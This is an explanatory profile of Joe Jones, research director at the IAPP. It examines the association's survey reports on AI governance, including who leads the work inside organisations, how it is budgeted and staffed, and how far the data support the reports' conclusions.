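# Joe Jones of the IAPP on AI governance and regulatory compliance

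## Who Joe Jones is and where his views appear

Joe Jones is a British lawyer and former civil servant who became director of research and insights at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) at the start of 2023. The IAPP is a membership body that researches privacy and AI governance, and trains and certifies people who work in those fields. Before joining, Jones ran the UK government's policy on sending personal data abroad. His public work since joining covers who does AI governance inside organisations, how organisations arrange it, and how they keep up with laws that differ between countries. Most of this work is published under the IAPP's name and with co-authors, so identifying his own views takes some care.

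AI governance here means the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how it builds, buys and uses AI, and shows that it meets its legal duties. For example, a company that wants software to rank job applicants needs someone to answer for that decision, someone to ask what could go wrong, and evidence of why it approved the purchase. Ivan Houlihan asks for much the same in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, a guest article that the IAPP published in November 2026. He wants each use of AI to have an owner, a risk assessment and grounds for approval. The job of AI governance is still being defined. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published by the IAPP in September 2026, Ashley Casovan separates the executives who answer for oversight from the professionals who support them, and her open questions include whether every organisation needs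 an AI governance manager.

Many of the legal duties come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and requires either disclosure or nothing for most others. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have separate duties, which are heavier for the most powerful models.

### Career

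Jones studied law at Oxford and joined Covington & Burling, an American law firm, where he worked in London and Brussels. He said in *Navigating Digital Entropy*, an autumn 2024 episode of Red Clover Advisors' podcast, that he had pictured himself doing human rights work in court, but he qualified as a corporate lawyer. Much of his early work was on intellectual property. Then clients began to ask about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. They weren't sure it had "got legs", he told a reporter for AdExchanger's *Noodling The Nuances Of Consent With The IAPP’s New Research Director* (2023). The reporter dates these questions to around 2018, but they probably began earlier, since Jones said on the podcast that a very early draft of the law had kept him busy, and the EU adopted the final text in 2016.

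He also worked on the Schrems litigation, two cases that grew out of complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015) struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that had let companies send Europeans' data across the Atlantic. The court heard the second case in July 2019, and a year later its *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020) struck down Safe Harbour's successor, Privacy Shield.

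Jones's role in these cases is unclear. The AdExchanger profile conflates the two and places him on a team acting for Microsoft, but in at least the second case the firm's client was BSA, a trade body for software companies. Covington (2019) named five lawyers on its team for that hearing. Jones is not among them, although the wording allows for others. The only other source is his own account that he was "quite heavily involved" in the first case and then took part in the second. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but the detail is too uncertain to support much.

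A part of the second judgment that got less attention matters for the rest of his career. The court upheld standard contractual clauses, the template contracts that most companies use to send data abroad. But it required the sender to check, for each transfer, whether the destination country's law protects the data well enough, as Covington's lawyers explained in Inside Privacy's *EU's Highest Court Strikes Down Privacy Shield*. That is a lot of work for a small firm. A government can spare companies this work by assessing the whole country once, and making those assessments became Jones's job.

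Shortly before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Jones wrote a law review article on what the UK might want to do about data transfers if it left the EU. The article, with some luck, led to his doing that work for the government. He spent about three years in government, first as deputy head of digital trade policy at the Department for International Trade. He then moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), where he headed the team responsible for data adequacy, according to Bruegel's *Joe Jones*, a speaker biography from the time. He finished as deputy director for international data transfers. Politico named him the fourth most influential "rulemaker" in Europe in 2022, according to his staff profile, IAPP's *Joe Jones*.

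Jones left the British civil service on 31 December 2022 and started at the IAPP the next day, according to a record published by DCMS. British officials need approval for the jobs they take on leaving, and his was unconditional, so he faced no waiting period and no limits on whom he could contact. He moved to the United States for the post and had been there about two years when K Royal interviewed him for Serious Privacy's *The Volatile Side of Privacy & Data Protection (with Joe Jones)*, released in March 2025.

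The IAPP (2023) announced a privacy job for Jones, covering law and policy, data protection management and privacy technology. The announcement does not mention AI. He began working on AI later, as the association widened its remit, and came to it as a specialist in data transfers.

### What data adequacy work involves

Data adequacy is a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without extra safeguards. In the IAPP's 2021 interview *The UK's new plans for data transfers*, Jones, then an official, explained how the UK reaches such a finding. Officials first decide whether a country is worth assessing by looking at its rules in outline and at whether an independent body oversees them. They then collect evidence with the other government's help, using a standard template, and make a recommendation to the secretary of state. The secretary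 of state must consult the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, before deciding. If the secretary of state finds the country adequate, the government lays regulations before Parliament.

South Korea was the first country to go through this whole process after Brexit. The UK named it as a priority in August 2021, along with the United States, Australia, Singapore, Colombia and Dubai's financial centre, and the two governments agreed a deal in principle in July 2022. John Whittingdale, then the minister for data, wrote in *The UK's new, bold approach to international data transfers* (2021) that officials would consider the rule of law, respect for human rights, whether a regulator exists and does its job, and how the law is enforced as well as what it says. They concluded that South Korea's protection was good enough. The regulations went to Parliament on 23 November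 2022 and, according to UK government guidance (2022), took effect on 19 December, twelve days before Jones left.

In practice, a British company with customers in Seoul no longer had to put special contracts in place before sending their details there. The UK government's *UK finalises landmark data decision with South Korea* estimated that this would save businesses £11 million a year in compliance costs and add £3.8 million a year to exports. These are forecasts by the department that made the decision, and they are small sums for a national economy. Unlike the EU's arrangement with South Korea, the decision also covered credit information, which banks and lenders use to identify customers and verify payments.

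The principle behind all this is that two laws can differ in form and still protect people about equally well. Jones said in the 2021 interview that no two countries will have the same framework and that the outcome is what matters. He was explaining government policy, and Whittingdale had written nearly the same sentence six months earlier, including the phrase "no two countries", and had called the approach "outcomes-based". Jones may well have helped to write the policy, and he may well agree with it, but neither can be established from the interview.

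### The IAPP, its income and its neutrality

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and has its headquarters in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It says in *Mission and background* that it has more than 100,000 professionals and members in 155 countries, and that its purpose is to "define, promote and improve" the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility. Under US tax law it is a business league, a type of non-profit that also includes chambers of commerce.

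The IAPP's revenue in 2024 was $71.3 million, about two and a half times the figure for 2017, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. About 89% of it came from membership, training, certification exams and conferences, nearly all the rest from investments and the sale of assets, and nothing from donations. The filings don't show how much each service brings in, but in 2023 the association spent almost $10 million on conferences and meetings and paid the testing company Pearson $1.3 million to run exams, according to the copy of that year's filing in Intellispect's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. The same filing lists research as one of the association's programmes, alongside training and events.

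The IAPP sells four certificates, including the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Jones's department publishes the surveys of how fast the AI governance profession is growing, who employs its members and what they are paid. The IAPP would therefore benefit from a finding such as "organisations need more trained AI governance staff". That doesn't make the surveys wrong, but readers have reason to check who answered the questions before relying on such a finding.

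The IAPP also calls itself "policy neutral". In a background sheet from about 2020, it explained that it does not advocate or lobby for any policy position on privacy, and its 2023 filing lists no payments to outside lobbyists. Its staff still comment on policy. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, the association's managing director in Washington, writes about the latest proposals to control AI development in *A view from DC* (December 2026). In an editor's note on the column, the IAPP repeats that it is neutral and explains that it publishes opinion so that members can hear a range of views.

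This leaves a research director plenty of room to comment on the law, but little to say whether a law is good. Jones's remarks to AdExchanger in early 2023 are typical. Ireland's regulator had just ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over the way it justified personalised advertising, and some commentators had concluded that companies would now always need users' consent. Jones called that conclusion premature. He said the regulators had criticised Meta for being unclear and had not ruled out a contract as a legal basis. He gave no opinion on whether personalised advertising ought to require consent. Advertisers probably liked his reading more than privacy campaigners did, but it was an interpretation of the decision, which the courts could confirm or reject.

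The IAPP promises neutrality about laws, but not about whether organisations should give privacy and AI governance staff more money and authority. It supports giving them more, and promoting those professions is part of its stated purpose.

### Telling his views from his employer's

The co-written reports contain the most evidence but reveal the least about Jones's own views. His staff profile lists many of them, including the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which is based on a survey of the field, and the *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. Several people work on each report and the IAPP publishes it, so the findings belong jointly to the IAPP and the authors, and outsiders cannot tell which sentences Jones wrote. The argument in a foreword is his if he alone signs it, although he is still introducing his employer's product, and is a joint view if two people sign. Press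 release quotations are attributed to him, but organisations draft and approve such statements with care, so it is safest to read them as the IAPP's position.

Conference programmes give only limited evidence of Jones's views. The profile names him as moderator of fourteen sessions, on subjects from advertising technology to geopolitics, and a moderator's job is to get other people to talk. Even when he was a speaker, the organiser may have chosen the session's title. ITIF's *Joe Jones*, a speaker page on the Washington think tank's site, lists him on a November 2023 panel called "Agreeing to Disagree: The Need for More Interoperable Tech Policies", but the title alone doesn't prove that he sees such a need. Articles are better evidence, and the profile lists several from 2023 in the IAPP's own outlets, on subjects including transatlantic data transfers and UK reform.

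Long interviews are the best source for his views, because he speaks without a script and switches between "we" and "I". On the Red Clover podcast he says "we" when he describes the IAPP's research, including its idea of "digital entropy", the disorder that comes from too many overlapping rules and technologies. He says "I" when he reacts to the research, as when he was "really surprised" at how many companies set up a new committee for each new technology. The hosts' written summary of the episode is less reliable. It describes the report as urging companies to adopt a particular structure and stop relying on ad hoc committees, but Jones told listeners who wanted solutions from the report to "pause", because it documented how organisations were coping, imperfectly. The transcript is machine-made and garbles some words, so his quoted wording may not be exact.

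A point is also more likely to be his own view if he repeats it after changing employers. In 2021, speaking for the government, he said that officials had to understand the cultural context of privacy. He may have been repeating a ministerial line, since Whittingdale had said something similar. Three years later, the podcast's hosts asked him for a privacy tip for friends outside the field. He said "culture" and explained that Mongolia's data protection law forbids security cameras in private karaoke rooms.

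## What the IAPP's survey of AI governance work found

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is a 63-page account of how organisations staff, fund and structure AI governance. Richard Sentinella, Evi Fuelle and colleagues including Jones wrote it for the IAPP and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Jones and Fuelle, who is Credo AI's global policy director, signed the foreword.

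### The argument of the foreword

Jones and Fuelle write that AI governance "is not just a compliance exercise". They argue that AI makes companies faster and more competitive, but that a company can adopt it with confidence only if it is certain its systems are safe and accountable. Governance provides that certainty, and so removes an obstacle to adoption. They expect companies that can't adopt AI to fall behind, and the first penalties under AI laws to push reluctant companies to act.

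They cite as a precedent the practice of building privacy and security into products from the start, which they say has "always enabled businesses to act faster". The foreword offers no evidence for this strong claim. Early checks can save time, because redesigning a finished product is slow and expensive. But checks also take time, and many projects would have caused no trouble without them. Whether a company gains or loses overall probably depends on how risky its projects are and how quickly its reviewers work.

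Jones also told Legaltech News, in an article that Treasury & Risk republished, that AI governance staff may do better to ask for money by arguing that it "will help innovation" than by citing legal duty. This may well be good advice for winning a budget, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### How the IAPP gathered its data

The IAPP invited its members worldwide to take a survey in April and May 2024, according to the method note in its *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024). The survey had 78 questions, 25 of them on AI governance, and 671 people in 45 countries and territories responded. About 65% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America and 24% for organisations headquartered in Europe. The organisations had 24,565 employees on average, although a fifth had annual revenue below $100 million.

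The survey's respondents volunteered. Members of a professional body for privacy and AI governance who are willing to answer 78 questions on the subject probably work at organizations that take it more seriously than most, so the survey is a poor guide to companies in general.

Most respondents also appear to be privacy staff. The IAPP describes them in the privacy report as people with an "existing privacy job". Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* (2026) that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias" into the IAPP's research.

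The survey answers were nearly a year old when the report came out in April 2025 and are now about two and a half years old. The IAPP used the same survey for its 2024 reports on privacy governance and, according to an IAPP press release, on digital governance, so agreement between the three reports is not independent confirmation.

Seven companies supplied case studies: Mastercard, IBM, the telecoms company TELUS, the consultancies Boston Consulting Group and Kroll, the recruitment company Randstad and the AI developer Cohere. None describes a programme that failed. The case studies show how a programme runs, but not how well it works.

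### Whether governance helps adoption

Some 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was between 88% and 90% among organisations that used AI for purposes such as automating processes or dealing with customers, and 30% among those not using it. Sentinella and colleagues suggest that organisations working on governance without using AI may be taking a "governance first" approach, putting controls in place before they use it.

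The same chart has a better figure for their purpose. Of the organisations that expected to start using AI within a year, 76% were already working on governance, almost the same as the overall share. But "working on" could cover anything from a draft policy to a staffed department. The case studies also suggest a different order, in which companies tried AI on a small scale, then set up a formal programme before using it more widely.

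These findings don't show that governance speeds adoption. Sentinella and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which came first. A company that adopts AI then has AI to govern, so the two would be correlated even if governance slowed adoption. About one in ten organisations already using AI weren't working on governance, so they evidently didn't need it to start using AI.

Other surveys offer little support for the foreword's claim. OneTrust's *The 2025 AI-Ready Governance Report* (2025) covers 1,250 IT decision-makers, 70% of whom said their ability to govern AI was often at odds with the speed of AI projects. OneTrust also sells governance software, so it has an interest in showing that older methods can't keep up. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% believed employees in their organisation were using AI, but only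 22% said the return had met or exceeded expectations. Jones and Fuelle could still be right in a narrower sense, because governance might help a company move from scattered use by employees to larger projects that pay off.

Testing that would mean comparing similar projects at companies with and without a governance programme, to see how long each took and how many reached customers. The IAPP didn't collect this data, and its respondents may not have had it, since 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as a challenge in reporting on AI governance.

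The IAPP's next survey, in spring 2025, came closer to the question but recorded duties and opinions. According to the infographic for the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), 74% of digital governance professionals have innovation or business growth among their tasks, and half believe that senior leaders don't understand or appreciate how they can help with it. In the full report, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) were more cautious than the foreword had been, writing that effective governance "may help accelerate" innovation.

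### Who is in charge, and with what resources

Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams had it in another 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. Very few organisations had a separate AI governance department.

Privacy staff take part in AI governance far more often than they lead it. In addition to the respondents whose privacy team was already in charge, 57% of respondents expected theirs to become more involved. Together, the two groups suggest that privacy staff have some part in the work at nearly four organisations in five.

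AdExchanger gave a very different figure in 2026, reporting that privacy has primary responsibility at 67% of companies. This is probably a misreading of an IAPP infographic, where 67% appears next to almost the same words but is the share of respondents at privacy-led organisations who felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act.

About 39% of organisations had an AI governance committee, including committees that discuss AI among other topics. When the IAPP asked what made the work difficult, 49% of respondents chose a poor understanding of AI, 49% a poor understanding of compliance duties, 39% unclear expectations, and only 10% a lack of support from the board. Jones told Legaltech News that many of the problems "start at home", with departments and levels of seniority expecting different things. In October 2026, he and Brandon LaLonde still named "structural, organizational shortcomings"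 as a difficulty in *Digital Risk Report 2026*.

Of the respondents, 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient, 18% called it sufficient and the rest were unsure. Most also said their privacy budget was too small, and most people who run a programme would like more money for it. The answers may therefore reflect how staff see budgets in general more than any particular neglect of AI governance.

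Sentinella and colleagues misdescribe their own data on the largest budgets. They write that budgets above $5 million "show the same pattern" as those between $1 million and $4.9 million, which 55% of respondents called insufficient. But in their chart, 62% of respondents with budgets above $5 million said the budget was enough, and 31% said it wasn't. Every percentage given for this group is a multiple of one thirteenth, so it probably contains only 13 organisations, which is too few to support either version.

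The staffing figures are also hard to interpret. Only 10 of the 671 respondents, or 1.5%, said they would need no more staff over the following year, and Sentinella and colleagues conclude that few organisations are satisfied with their staffing. But the report sometimes refers to "additional" staff and sometimes to people "needed for AI governance in the next year". If respondents gave the total number they would need, zero meant they needed nobody at all, and the 1.5% is not evidence of a shortage. Only 8% of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals, and Sentinella and colleagues found no sign that teams would grow much in 2025.

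The report also gives two figures for the share of organisations that struggled to find qualified people, 23.5% in the summary and 31% in the chart. It doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may be a share of all respondents and the higher one a share of only the 77% working on AI governance, since 31% of 77% is about 24%.

The chapter on hiring also advertises the IAPP's own AI governance certificate. It quotes Heather Domin, an executive at the technology company HCLTech, who says the certificate "stands out when recruiting new staff".

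### How Mastercard reviews an AI project

Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams began working together when the company was preparing for the GDPR. In 2022, after almost five years of this collaboration, the company brought them into a central AI governance programme. Its core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists.

When a department wants to use AI, the core team screens the project with a risk assessment, as part of the company's wider risk management. The team spends most of its effort on projects that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It calls in specialists for particular risks, such as an intellectual property lawyer when someone else might own the material.

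Anything that might be high-risk goes to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The team and the council then advise the department on what it must do to reduce the risks. This lets a small team cover a large company, because most projects need neither the council nor a specialist. The case study doesn't give the number of projects the council has changed or stopped, or the time a review takes.

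IBM's Chief Privacy Office similarly extended its GDPR compliance system to AI, and was later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Randstad, the legal and data protection department spotted the legal issues in 2018 and brought in IT. The work moved further from IT after a chief technology officer left. Where the work ended up seems to have depended as much on who raised the problem and who happened to leave as on any judgement about which team would do it best.

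### Whether privacy or ethics teams are better leaders

Sentinella and colleagues nevertheless conclude that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are "likely the better choice" to lead AI governance, and that IT and internal audit are poor candidates. They base this on a question about confidence in complying with the EU AI Act. 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident, but the share varied with the department in charge.

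| Department in charge | Share of organisations | Approximate number | Confident of complying | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 40 | 74% | ±14 points |
| Privacy | 22% | 148 | 67% | ±8 points |
| IT | 17% | 114 | 36% | ±9 points |

The numbers of organisations are calculated from the percentages and the total of 671. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who were confident and n is the number of organisations. For ethics and compliance this gives 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/40), or about 0.14. If these 40 organisations were a random sample of a larger group, that group's share would probably lie between 60% and 88%. For privacy the range is 59% to 75%. The seven-point gap between the two has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the survey doesn't show which group is more confident.

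The 31-point gap between privacy and IT is different. Its margin is about 12 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

All these margins may be too small. The IAPP says security leads AI governance at 24 organisations, or 5%, which suggests that only about 480 people answered those questions. Percentages elsewhere in its report fit about 34 organisations where ethics and compliance leads, which would widen that group's margin to 15 points. The formula also assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers.

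The case against internal audit is even weaker. Sentinella and colleagues point out that 38% of the internal audit group were "not at all confident", compared with 14% overall. But the group's percentages are consistent with a group of eight, in which 38% would be three people.

Privacy teams and legal and compliance teams are the most common leaders of AI governance, in equal shares. The report gives no confidence figure for organisations where legal and compliance teams lead, probably because they didn't differ significantly from the rest, so it offers almost no evidence about which of the two arrangements is better.

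The confidence scores are also hard to interpret because respondents could answer that the Act didn't apply to their organisation. 23% did, and another 12% didn't know or had no opinion. Among those who gave a view on their ability to comply, about 79% were confident. A low score for a department can therefore mean that few of its organisations expected to comply, or that the Act applied to few of them. IT-led organisations were less likely to use AI, and among all organisations not using it, 46% said the Act didn't apply to them and only 19% were confident. This could explain part of IT's low score, but the report doesn't break down the answers in enough detail to tell how much.

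Organisation size could explain some of the score for ethics teams. The organisations they lead have 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 overall. Larger companies can afford more lawyers and specialists, and Sentinella and colleagues link size to confidence.

Who answered the survey could also produce a gap between privacy-led and IT-led programmes, even if both did equally good work. A privacy officer who runs the AI governance programme knows what it has done and has some reason to think well of it. A privacy officer at a company where IT runs the programme may know little about it and have less confidence in it.

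Nobody checked the answers against an audit or a regulator's decision. The survey closed before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so respondents were predicting how well they would comply. In its privacy report, the IAPP calls confidence only a "possible proxy" for compliance, and there is more reason for caution here because nobody had to follow the Act yet.

Survey respondents at privacy-led organisations were more confident than those at IT-led ones. This does not show that privacy teams handle AI governance better, and the wider case for them needs other evidence. Sentinella and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that there is "no one single path".

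### Newer figures

The IAPP repeated its governance survey in 2026. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) urged readers to take part, so these respondents were volunteers too. The IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), an index of digital risks published that June, reports on nearly 600 people who each chose their three most important risks from a list of 22. The most common choice, at 24%, was a political and policy focus on giving governance and compliance less priority, while 20% chose a lack of budget and resources for governance and 18% chose businesses giving governance a lower priority.

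If respondents had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received about 14%, so money is a more common worry than most, but not an overwhelming one. The 20% can't be compared with the 64% who called their budgets insufficient in 2024, because a person can think the budget is too small and still choose three other risks. AdExchanger reported in 2026 that 48% of companies told the IAPP they lacked the budget and resources for governance professionals. It didn't identify the survey or the question, so the 48% isn't good evidence that the shortage has eased.

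*Navigate* doesn't cover who leads AI governance or how confident organisations are of complying with the EU AI Act. TrustArc's *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026) has a newer figure on the Act, putting readiness at 72%, up from 61%. Companies have had two more years to prepare since the IAPP asked, so some improvement is likely. But TrustArc, a privacy software company, surveyed different people and sells products to companies preparing for the Act.

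## Whether privacy teams should lead AI governance

The main argument for putting privacy teams in charge of AI governance is that they already have much of what the job needs. Jones makes this argument in his foreword to the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, writing that "the people, techniques and tools" of privacy work have matured and that the profession is now in a prominent position to take on AI governance, cybersecurity and content moderation. He compares privacy's trained workforce to the scaffolding in a Seamus Heaney poem, from which masons build a solid wall.

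According to the report, many companies already run privacy impact assessments, in which staff check what a project will do with personal data. Privacy staff also have access to senior management. About 84% of respondents worked at companies where the most senior privacy employee was a director or higher, and for nearly a quarter that person was at least an executive vice president.

The techniques are less solid than the foreword suggests. Only 46% of respondents said their organisation ran impact assessments regularly on set triggers, and 24% said it ran them ad hoc. A company that assesses projects only ad hoc has little to extend to AI. Jones also writes that the wall "has been built" for the nine in ten respondents with at least some confidence in their privacy programme. But only 21% of respondents were totally confident, while 70% were somewhat confident.

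On Red Clover Advisors' podcast in October 2024, Jones gave what is probably a better reason. Privacy staff know what data the company holds, how it collected the data and what could go wrong in using it. The people running AI projects want to know the same things. He said privacy teams were using this knowledge to escape their reputation as a "department of no". More than a year later, *At-a-Glance* (LaLonde, Jones and Kanthasamy, 2026) used nearly the same words, so the view seems to be both his and his employer's.

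Jones's firmest statement in favor of privacy teams leading AI governance is in the AI governance report he co-wrote, which calls them "likely the better choice". He does not say in the foreword or the interview that they should always be in charge. On the podcast he was surprised that companies kept giving privacy leaders more to do while privacy law was changing so quickly, and joked that they must have "25-hour days".

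His conference sessions add little. His IAPP profile gives only the titles of "Evolving jobs in privacy" and "Benchmarking Your AI Governance Program", the latter of which he moderated in 2025. In *Celebrating Another Year of Privacy and AI Governance*, Valentino (2026) summarises a panel that included Jones that year. The panel discussed how compliance is becoming a "strategic driver for innovation", but Valentino doesn't attribute that view to Jones in particular.

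### How many privacy staff do AI work

In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 55% of respondents worked in teams with AI governance duties. The survey report also gives a figure of 68%, which covers only respondents who had taken on any new duty. The two figures are consistent, because 80% of respondents had taken on a new duty and 68% of 80% is about 54%. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had AI duties. Jones said on the podcast that over 80% of privacy leaders had taken on duties outside privacy, but the report gives that figure for privacy staff and teams.

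Most of these people contribute to AI governance without leading it, and the figures don't show that employers thought privacy staff were the best people for the work. In *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections* (2026), a personal account of the association's annual summit, an IAPP board member suggests that privacy teams are taking on AI partly because their status and budgets seem to be declining. The post credits this point to a speech by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. If this is right, the 55% partly reflects privacy teams' worries about their future.

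### Digital entropy and three ways to organise

The IAPP treats AI governance as one of several new duties that companies have to fit together. It calls the joint management of privacy, AI, cybersecurity, data and online safety "digital governance", and the disorder that makes it necessary "digital entropy". Jones explained on the podcast that new laws overlap and may conflict, while companies need to turn them into something their staff can act on. Online advertising in the EU, for example, falls under both privacy and competition law. "Entropy" is a metaphor borrowed from physics, where, as he put it, the disorder is irreversible, whereas companies try to restore order.

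The term first appeared in the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024*, which Jones wrote with Saz Kanthasamy and Lynsey Burke. In the IAPP's press release, Jones said that many organisations were struggling with "whether and how to define and cohere digital governance". Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's chief executive, went further, saying organisations "now must prioritize appointing leadership".

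Kanthasamy writes in *The increasing need to address digital governance* that the research included interviews with more than 20 senior decision-makers. The IAPP drew three models from these interviews and calls them analog, augmented and aligned.

In an analog bank, each department keeps its existing duties and takes on some new ones. The privacy team checks how the chatbot uses customer data, the security team checks who can get into it, and each reports to its own executive. This needs no reorganisation. But if the two teams disagree, only someone at the top of the bank can settle it, and each team may assume that the other has checked whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Jones said many companies with this arrangement recognise that it may not last.

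An augmented bank has a common policy and committees drawn from several departments, so the people concerned can discuss the chatbot together, though they still report to their own departments. One company complained to the IAPP of "death by committee", and Jones wondered when the members got a chance to do their work. When the podcast's hosts asked who makes the final decision, Jones replied that companies were giving existing executives wider authority and longer job titles, which he called the "ampersand phenomenon". Such an executive makes the final decision only if they can overrule the committee.

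In an aligned bank, one executive, perhaps called the chief digital governance officer, answers for all these subjects and the specialist teams report to that person, so it is clear who decides about the chatbot. But few people understand privacy, security, AI and content moderation. Jones called such people "unicorns" who "really don't exist", and said the change takes years. He didn't mention the risk that an objection from the privacy or security team is easier to overrule when both teams have the same boss.

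The IAPP presents the models as levels of maturity, which implies that every company should want to become aligned. Kanthasamy is more careful, writing that the answer depends on the type of organisation, whether its leaders want better governance and what its competitors are doing. The IAPP hasn't shown that aligned companies break fewer laws or cause less harm.

### What the 2025 edition adds

Jones and colleagues surveyed more than 600 IAPP members in spring 2025 and found that 35% of organisations were analog, 48% augmented and 17% aligned. On the podcast, Jones had placed the "vast majority" in the analog group and few in the aligned one, but he was giving his impression after a small set of interviews. Some companies had no doubt reorganised since then, but reorganising takes years, so it is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

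The 2025 edition also warns more strongly that separate departments "may prove to be fundamentally inadequate" for risks that cross several subjects. The chatbot example shows why that is plausible, but the maturity figures don't test it.

Nine in ten respondents thought regulation helped their organisation use data and achieve business results, and only 1% chose having no regulation as the most likely way to improve digital innovation. The respondents' jobs exist largely because of regulation, so product managers might have answered differently.

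### Extending a privacy assessment to an AI system

A single assessment can show how far privacy work carries over to AI. Suppose a manufacturer of kitchen appliances wants an AI system to summarise customer complaints. In a traditional privacy assessment, the company would establish what personal data the system will use, for what purpose, who will see it and how long it will be kept. Under the principle of data minimisation, the company would also consider whether it could manage with less data.

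All these questions still apply, but some need more technical answers. To check data minimisation, Gu explains in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, the reviewer now has to find out which datasets the company has connected to the system, which documents the system can search, whether sensitive fields are masked and whether the system can retrieve files that the employee using it isn't allowed to see. The retention question also covers more, because the prompts and the summaries may themselves contain personal data, and the supplier may want to keep them to improve its model.

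The assessment now covers privacy thoroughly, but it can still miss the worst outcome. If the system summarises a series of complaints about an overheating kettle as complaints about the price, the manufacturer may leave a dangerous product on sale, even though nobody's data has been misused. A system that predicts when factory machines will fail might contain no personal data, so a privacy assessment might never begin.

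IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024), a diagram that Jones's profile lists among his contributions, draws the same boundary. Privacy and AI governance share impact assessments, risk management, training and incident response. But privacy covers "personal data only", while intellectual property, computing power and knowledge of machine learning belong to AI governance. The two can also conflict. A company testing whether a system treats ethnic groups equally may need data on ethnicity that a privacy team would normally tell it not to collect.

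A company can fix part of this by requiring an assessment for every use of AI, whether or not it involves personal data. The form is easy to change, but it is harder to find a reviewer who can tell whether the summaries are accurate.

### Security chiefs, a new profession or a committee

Gu, chief information security officer for China at the consumer health company Haleon, makes a good case for security chiefs. Most companies already know they should restrict access to sensitive data, but they may not be able to enforce this inside an AI system. A rule against uploading customer records to unapproved tools achieves little if nobody can detect the uploads. On this view, privacy teams write such rules but depend on security teams to carry them out, because security teams run the access controls, monitoring and incident response.

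But access controls can't settle whether a use of data is lawful or whether a hiring system is fair. Gu doesn't want the security chief to take over, and writes that none of the questions about AI suppliers "belongs neatly to one function".

The case for a separate profession comes from the IAPP itself. Between January and July 2026, Casovan and her colleagues collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, and combined them with IAPP surveys and outside research. They sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. A privacy team may be good at three or four of these, but it is not an obvious choice for the technical and product work. Casovan borrowed her template from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which used it to describe jobs in cybersecurity, a field that has already become a profession.

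However, the job profiles don't show who should lead. A company that adds AI to a privacy officer's duties may never advertise a post, and Casovan calls the work a "team sport" spread across many roles. The IAPP's 2024 privacy report also sensibly objects to creating a department for each technology, since companies would then need others for quantum computing and neurotechnology.

With a shared committee, a company doesn't have to choose one department to lead. CIO Dive (2025) reported that Jenny Le of the consultancy EY said at an IAPP summit that year that companies need both a good lawyer and a good IT specialist involved. Committees are also quick to set up and can draw on existing staff. Their weakness, as Jones described, is that nobody makes the decisions even though everyone attends. Houlihan's proposal to give each use of AI a responsible owner would solve much of this problem,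 because the committee could advise while the owner answers for the result.

### Whether the scarce skill is legal or technical

Jones and his critics mostly agree that AI governance needs several kinds of expertise. They disagree about which kind is hardest to get, and therefore about which department should take on the job first and rely on others for the expertise it lacks.

The best evidence for a shortage of technical skills comes from *State of Privacy 2026*, a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security staff. Technical expertise was the most common skills gap, at 54%, followed by experience with different technologies, at 52%. Knowledge of the relevant laws was also among the top three. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, respondents named a poor understanding of AI as often as a poor understanding of compliance duties.

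ISACA and the IAPP both have a commercial interest here. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA offers a certificate in technical privacy skills and is adding one focused on AI governance. The IAPP sells a certificate that competes with ISACA's.

Pay is a less direct measure of scarcity, but people have less reason to distort it. For *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people, at least 77% of whom held an IAPP certificate. In the technology sector, the median salary was $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles. That 8% gap is consistent with a modest shortage of technical workers.

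The survey also compared people by the subjects they cover.

| Work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |

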